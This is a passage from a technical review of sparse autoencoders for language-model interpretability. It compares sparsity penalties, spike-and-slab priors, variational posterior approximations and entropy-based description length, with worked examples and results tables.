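Jacquier and colleagues scored each latent by the similarity of the images that activated it most. In a vision transformer trained on labeled images, with 32 active latents on ImageNet, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.47 with the first penalty and to 0.41 with the second. Reconstruction did not get worse. The improvements were much smaller in two other vision models, and the second penalty did not raise the average score in every case. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty to increase this score on validation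 images, but a separate measure based on image labels also improved in almost every setting.

### Reconstruction and features

Gao and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at the same L0 is not the real goal. An SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent at a time, without revealing any structure. They therefore measured how well the best single latent detected each of 61 known properties of text, such as its language or sentiment. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs. This supports TopK as a way of finding features, provided the chosen properties are features of the language model.

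They also described latents of GPT-2 small using short patterns of tokens. The share of firings that these patterns predicted was more than 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false predictions. This suggests that TopK removes weak firings unrelated to a latent's main pattern, which is what a higher threshold without shrinkage should do.

Human ratings have not shown a clear difference between newer SAEs. In the Gemma 2 9B experiment, five people rated 405 randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, and the three types scored similarly. But a sample of this size would probably contain no high-frequency latents, since they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about the latents most likely to differ between the methods.

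Agreement between training runs gives some evidence for L1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares how often separate runs find the same latents. In language models where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in activations, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs reproduced their 50 most important latents 7 to 53 percentage points less often than their other latents. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reproduced 95–100% of their top 50 in every model. In the two Gemma models, no method reproduced its top 50 less often than its other latents.

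An experiment with Gated SAEs on GPT-2 suggests that penalizing magnitudes makes separate runs learn more similar latents. A standard Gated SAE penalizes only the gate, and separate runs shared 11% of their 50 most important latents. Adding a penalty on the final activations raised this to 98%. Reconstruction error also fell slightly, though L0 rose from 57 to 60. A further test used a weaker penalty and restricted which parameters its gradient reached. Runs shared 89% of their top latents when the gradient reached only the parameters that set the magnitudes, and 10% when it reached only the shared encoder.

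A possible explanation is that L1 can differ between columns that have the same penalty under a flat function. Suppose two perpendicular features are active on every token, one with strength 100 and the other with a strength that varies around 10. The L1 penalty is about 110 if two columns match these features. Rotating both columns by 45 degrees within their plane raises it to about 141, although the reconstruction is still perfect. Both pairs of columns give two strongly active latents, so L0, tanh and MCP do not distinguish between them. A concave penalty that never becomes flat would still be lower for the matching columns. With weight 1 and a small δ, the log penalty is about 6.9 for the matching columns and 8.5 for the rotated ones. We know of no test of whether a log penalty makes these latents more reproducible.

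## Spike-and-slab priors and firing frequency

A sparsity penalty can also be read as a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients before we see the data. *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (Bai, Ročková and George, 2020) explains that a penalized estimate is the most probable set of coefficients given the data, under a prior whose negative logarithm is the penalty. The L1 penalty corresponds to the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero but gives no probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. A spike-and-slab prior gives this a positive probability, so an analyst can calculate how likely each coefficient is to be nonzero.

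### From an inclusion probability to a price

In the point-mass version, each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad distribution (the slab). The number π is the inclusion probability. A particular support with k of the p variables has prior probability

πᵏ(1 − π)ᵖ⁻ᵏ

and the negative logarithm of this is a constant plus k·ln((1 − π)/π). Each active coefficient therefore has the same price, whatever its size, as under an L0 penalty. If the loss is half the squared error and the noise has standard deviation σ, the price is σ²·ln((1 − π)/π).

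For 50 active latents out of 32,768, π is 0.0015 and the penalty per active latent is 6.5σ², which corresponds to a hard threshold of 3.6σ. The slab raises the penalty because a broad distribution gives little probability to any one value. With orthonormal columns and a normal slab of standard deviation 20σ, we calculate that a coefficient is more likely than not to be nonzero once its least-squares estimate exceeds 4.4σ in magnitude. This is close to the threshold of 4.6 standard errors that excluded almost all false latents in the earlier discussion of BIC.

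Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization*, derive an L0 penalty from the same prior in another way. They give each parameter a random on-off gate and assume that each active parameter's value adds a fixed λ to the objective. They then drop the term that compares each gate's probability with its prior, which leaves the error plus λ times the expected number of active gates. Keeping that term would let a researcher specify how often a gate should be on, such as 10% of the time.

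### The spike-and-slab lasso

Ročková and George's spike-and-slab lasso replaces the point mass with a narrow Laplace distribution and uses a wide one as the slab. Alone, these would be L1 penalties with a large weight λ₀ and a small weight λ₁. The slope of the combined penalty at a coefficient β is

λ₁P(β) + λ₀(1 − P(β))

where P(β) is the probability that a coefficient of this size came from the slab:

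P(β) = 1/(1 + ((1 − π)/π)(λ₀/λ₁)exp(−(λ₀ − λ₁)|β|))

The table shows the slope for λ₀ = 20 and λ₁ = 1.

| Size of coefficient | Slope, π = 0.1 | Slope, π = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 16.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 18.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

This penalty is concave, so it shrinks small coefficients at nearly the spike's rate, λ₀, and large ones at only about the slab's rate, λ₁. Setting λ₀ equal to λ₁ gives the ordinary lasso, and letting λ₀ go to infinity gives the point-mass prior. The algorithm holds λ₁ fixed and raises λ₀ in steps, starting each step from the previous solution, which is a form of graduated nonconvexity.

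Bai and colleagues emphasize two advantages over earlier penalties. The shrinkage depends on the size of the coefficient, which is also true of SCAD and MCP, and the method learns π from the data, which is less common. With the default settings, it repeatedly sets π to (1 + k)/(1 + 2p), where k is the number of coefficients that are currently nonzero and p is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, π is 0.0035 if six are nonzero and 0.030 if 60 are. The evidence needed for one coefficient therefore depends on how many others are active.

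Bai and colleagues compared the methods on 500 simulated datasets, each with 100 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, including six true ones. The candidates came in blocks of 50, with a correlation of 0.9 within each block. We converted the reported error rates into counts.

| Method | False variables | True variables missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 27.8 | 0.5 |
| SCAD | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| MCP | 7.7 | 2.4 |
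| Spike-and-slab lasso | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Two of the review's authors invented the method. On gene-expression data from 120 rats, its prediction error was 0.011, slightly lower than the lasso's 0.012.

If an SAE learned a separate π for each token, it could use more latents on complicated tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that ordinary SAE losses treat the codes of successive tokens as independent and equally sparse, although the number of concepts needed to explain an activation can grow with context. A separate π for each token would relax the equal-sparsity assumption, but the loss would still treat the codes as independent.

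### What is proved about the posterior

The posterior is the distribution of the coefficients given the data. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, studied where it concentrates when the data come from a fixed sparse truth with k nonzero coefficients and normal noise. They use a point-mass prior with a Laplace slab and let n and p grow. Their main conditions are:

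- The prior on the number of nonzero coefficients falls quickly. Each additional one must lower the prior probability by a factor of at least the order of a power of p.
- Combinations of a few columns cannot come close to canceling.
- The slab is broad enough that it does little shrinking.

The posterior then concentrates around the true coefficients at about the same rate as the lasso, with a prediction error of order √(k log p) for noise of variance 1. It gives almost no probability to models much larger than the true one. If the prior falls faster than 1/p with each added coefficient, the total posterior probability of supports that contain the true one plus extra variables also goes to zero, however weak the true coefficients are. If the true coefficients also meet a minimum-signal condition, the posterior probability of the exact support approaches 1, even without the irrepresentable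 condition.

A prior that matches how often latents actually fire does not meet the theorem's condition. Under a prior that expects 50 active latents, a token with 50 is about as likely as one with 49, so the prior does not fall there. For the prior to fall by more than a factor of p with each added latent, starting from the first, π would have to be below roughly 1/p², or one in a billion for this dictionary. By our calculation, the prior's penalty on each active latent would alone then put the threshold at 6.4σ instead of 3.6σ.

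Castillo and colleagues also prove that the lasso's posterior is useless for measuring uncertainty, even though its most probable point is a good estimate. Suppose there are 10,000 orthonormal columns, ten true coefficients and noise of variance 1. A Laplace prior strong enough to set most estimates to zero still gives each irrelevant coefficient an average squared value of about 0.1 in the posterior. These add up to about 1,000, while k log p is only 92. So researchers can't expect sensible probabilities from treating an SAE's L1 penalty as a prior.

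### Reading an activation with probabilities

An ordinary SAE classifies a latent as either active or inactive, while a posterior gives the probability that it is active. With σ = 0.05, a slab of standard deviation 1 and the π of 0.0015 from above, that probability is 18% for an input of 0.20 and 95% for an input of 0.25. A hard threshold between these inputs would classify the latent as inactive at 0.20 and active at 0.25, with no measure of uncertainty.

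A posterior can also show that two similar columns explain an activation almost equally well. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.99 and the activation contains 0.3 of the first. If the noise on this token is zero, the posterior probability is 59% for the first latent alone, 41% for the second alone and less than 0.1% for both. A solver with an L0 penalty would return only the better-fitting column, and with typical noise it would return the wrong one on about a third of tokens.

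A safety monitor could therefore base its alarm on the probability that at least one of the two latents is active, instead of relying on a single one.

These probabilities assume the right dictionary and independent noise of known size, and an SAE has neither. If part of the residual is a feature with no latent of its own, the posterior may put high probability on the wrong latent.

### What mean-field approximations lose

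An exact posterior assigns a probability to each of the 2ᵖ supports, which is far too many to compute for every token. Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution from a simpler family. This is usually a mean-field family, which treats the coefficients as independent and needs only an inclusion probability, a mean and a variance for each. An SAE encoder that output a separate probability for each latent would make the same approximation.

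Ray and Szabó (2019), in *Variational Bayes for high-dimensional linear regression with sparse priors*, prove that the mean-field approximation to a spike-and-slab posterior still estimates the coefficients and predicts the response at the optimal rate, under conditions on the columns similar to those of Castillo and colleagues. However, the approximation cannot represent that two variables tend to be selected together, or that only one of them should be.

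*Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (Li, Golub and Lu, 2026) gives a simple example in which exactly one of two variables is active, each with probability ½. An independent distribution with the same inclusion probabilities assigns ¼ to each of the four supports, including the two impossible ones where both or neither are active. In our example with probabilities of 59% and 41%, independence would imply a 24% chance that neither latent is active, although the exact posterior gives this almost no probability.

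The usual method would not give 59% and 41%, because it minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of distance that heavily penalizes giving probability to supports the posterior rules out. The best independent approximation therefore puts nearly all its probability on the first latent, though putting it on the second is also a local minimum. Ray and Szabó found in simulations that the standard algorithm can get stuck in a poor local minimum if it updates the variables in a bad order, and that starting with the variables that have the largest preliminary estimates helps. *A variational Bayes approach to inference for low-dimensional parameters* (2024) notes more generally that mean-field methods are often overconfident because they underestimate the posterior variance.

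Changing the measure of distance does not remove the problem. *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression* (Bsila, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses a family of divergences that can favor either covering several explanations or settling on one. But its approximation still treats the coefficients as independent, so it cannot represent "one explanation or the other" under any of these divergences.

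A mixture of independent distributions can represent several explanations, with one component for each. Li and colleagues tested mixtures on 250 datasets small enough to compute the exact posterior. On every dataset, the mixtures estimated inclusion probabilities and joint supports better than mean field did. The gains shrank as variables became more correlated. With two groups of correlated variables, the average KL divergence from the exact posterior fell by 68% at a correlation of 0.7 but by only 21% at 0.99. With 100 candidate variables, inclusion probabilities did not clearly improve. An SAE has hundreds of times as many candidates and must repeat the inference on every token.

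### The price of a firing depends on how often a latent fires

In an ordinary regression, analysts usually give every variable the same inclusion probability, because a single dataset contains little information about each one. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026) uses different probabilities, obtained by asking a language model which variables seem important. An SAE doesn't need this outside information, because the same latents recur across billions of tokens and training could learn each latent's inclusion probability from its firing frequency.

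Suppose latent j has inclusion probability πⱼ and fires on a share fⱼ of tokens. Its average cost per token is

fⱼ·log₂(1/πⱼ) + (1 − fⱼ)·log₂(1/(1 − πⱼ))

in bits. This is lowest when πⱼ = fⱼ, where it equals the binary entropy H(fⱼ), so the total cost is the sum of the latents' entropies. If all latents had to share one learned π, the total would be m·H(L0/m), which depends only on L0 and the number of latents m.

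We calculated what this implies for two latents with an average frequency of 0.1.

| Frequencies | L0 | Sum of squared frequencies | Sum of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.94 bits |
| 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.78 bits |

L0 is the same in both cases. The quadratic-frequency penalty that Smith and colleagues used against high-frequency latents is lower for the even split, while the entropy is lower for the uneven split because it is a concave function of frequency.

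For a latent with firing frequency f, one more firing adds log₂((1 − f)/f) bits to the entropy. This is 20 bits for a latent that fires on one token in a million, 3.2 bits at a frequency of 0.1 and zero at a frequency of 0.5. If we ignore the slab, the corresponding thresholds are 5.3σ, 2.1σ and zero. The threshold therefore falls as frequency rises, whereas the quadratic penalty makes it rise.

A prior that accurately described how often features occur might therefore favor the dense latents that practitioners try to remove. If a language model always tracks its position in a sentence, a latent for position should need little evidence to fire. The retraining experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that at least the subspace of such latents is real. But a low entropy doesn't show that a latent matches a feature, because the same prior would also reduce the penalty on a frequent latent that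 mixes several unrelated features.

Learned probabilities could also reinforce themselves during training. A latent that fires often is penalized less and may then fire more, while one that fires rarely is penalized more and may stop firing entirely. Starting with one shared π and learning separate probabilities later might reduce this risk, much as the adaptive lasso for SAEs kept its weights equal early in training.

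### Description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) also arrive at the sum of entropies, but by treating an SAE as a way to transmit activations. They prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. The message must include the size of each active latent as well as which latents are active. They estimate that, at 7 bits per value, a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs at most 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but the SAE loses 7% of the variance.

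The bits for sizes don't affect our comparison of the two pairs of latents, because both pairs have the same L0. But with these bits included, a firing adds bits even when f is one half.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length mainly to decide when an SAE should split features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Using three latents always gives a lower L0. But if A and B are independent, we calculate that the latents' entropies add up to 0.95 bits with three latents and 0.94 with two, so identifying the active latents takes slightly fewer bits without splitting. If the two features occur together on 5% of tokens, the total for three latents falls to 0.86 bits.

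Entropy does not prevent absorption, however. If dogs appear on 10% of tokens and border collies on 1%, separate "dog" and "border collie" latents take 0.55 bits to encode. If the "dog" latent stays off for border collies, they take 0.52. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in a tree and encoding a specific latent only when its parent is active, which also brings the separate latents down to 0.52 bits. But the separate latents still fire more often than the absorbing ones, which adds 0.07 bits at 7 bits per value. A tree-shaped prior would therefore remove most, but not all, of the incentive to absorb.

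The paper's only experiment uses images of handwritten digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned something close to whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments.

### Variational SAEs on a language model

The closest test on a language model uses a standard normal prior instead of a spike-and-slab prior. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the 512-dimensional activations of a one-layer model. The encoder of a variational SAE produces a normal distribution for each latent. Training samples a value from this distribution, and a KL term pulls the distribution toward the prior. TopK then selects 256 latents. Baker and Li hypothesized that the noise would limit how much information each latent could carry and so push the dictionary toward more general features.

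In the version with a fixed variance, the code draws no random values and the KL term becomes half the sum of the squared means, so the variational SAE is a TopK SAE with a squared penalty. After Baker and Li matched five implementation details, the variance explained by the two differed by only 0.0003, with 13 training runs of each.

The squared penalty made the latents' firing frequencies more even. In plain TopK SAEs, 75% of latents fired less than a tenth as often as they would if all were used equally. With the penalty, almost none did, but the variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.846. A normal prior should have this evening effect, since splitting an activation equally between two latents with the same direction halves the sum of squares. An entropy cost would instead make the frequencies less even.

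When training did draw random values, the variance explained fell to 0.33. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.35, so most of the damage came from the noise. The noise changed which latents TopK selected because it was at least 80 times larger than the typical gap between the last latent selected and the first one left out. In one trained SAE, two passes over the same token had a support overlap of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for random choices. Reducing the noise as far as the design allowed raised the overlap to 0.29 and the variance explained to 0.75.

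JumpReLU's selection was more stable, but it did not always stay at its target sparsity. With a target of 256 active latents, it had between 122 and 331, depending on the noise.

These results are not evidence against spike-and-slab priors. A normal distribution puts no extra probability on zero, and the noise disrupted the selection of latents instead of representing uncertainty about it. Baker and Li suggest making the decision to activate a latent random, and mention a spike-and-slab prior as another possibility. The setting was also unusually dense. If all latents were used equally, each would fire on 12.5% of tokens and count as a high-frequency latent.

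### Has anyone trained a spike-and-slab SAE?

In three searches of arXiv, we found no SAE with a true spike-and-slab prior trained on a language model's activations. The idea is much older than SAEs for language models. *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) describes a model in which each hidden unit has its own learned probability of being active, a normal slab and a dictionary column of length one. Its prior is close to the one in our entropy calculation. *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020) applied a spike-and-slab prior to text, but its autoencoder encodes sentences rather than the activations of an existing model.

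In *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026) use an autoencoder with a spike-and-slab prior for problems such as reconstructing CT scans. Their encoder gives each latent a probability of being active, a mean and a variance. Training also learns the prior probability that a latent is active, but all latents share this probability, so the prior does not favor uneven firing frequencies.

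A language-model version would need a separate inclusion probability for each latent and a random gate that can be trained by gradient descent. Botteghi and Fasel describe a suitable gate, sampled from the hard-concrete distribution. A random value between 0 and 1 is stretched slightly beyond both ends of that range and then clipped, so the gate can be exactly off or on and still provide a useful gradient. A Gated SAE would be a natural place to try this because it already has a separate gate. Comparing shared and separate inclusion probabilities at the same L0 would show whether a language model's activations favor dense latents, as the entropy argument suggests.
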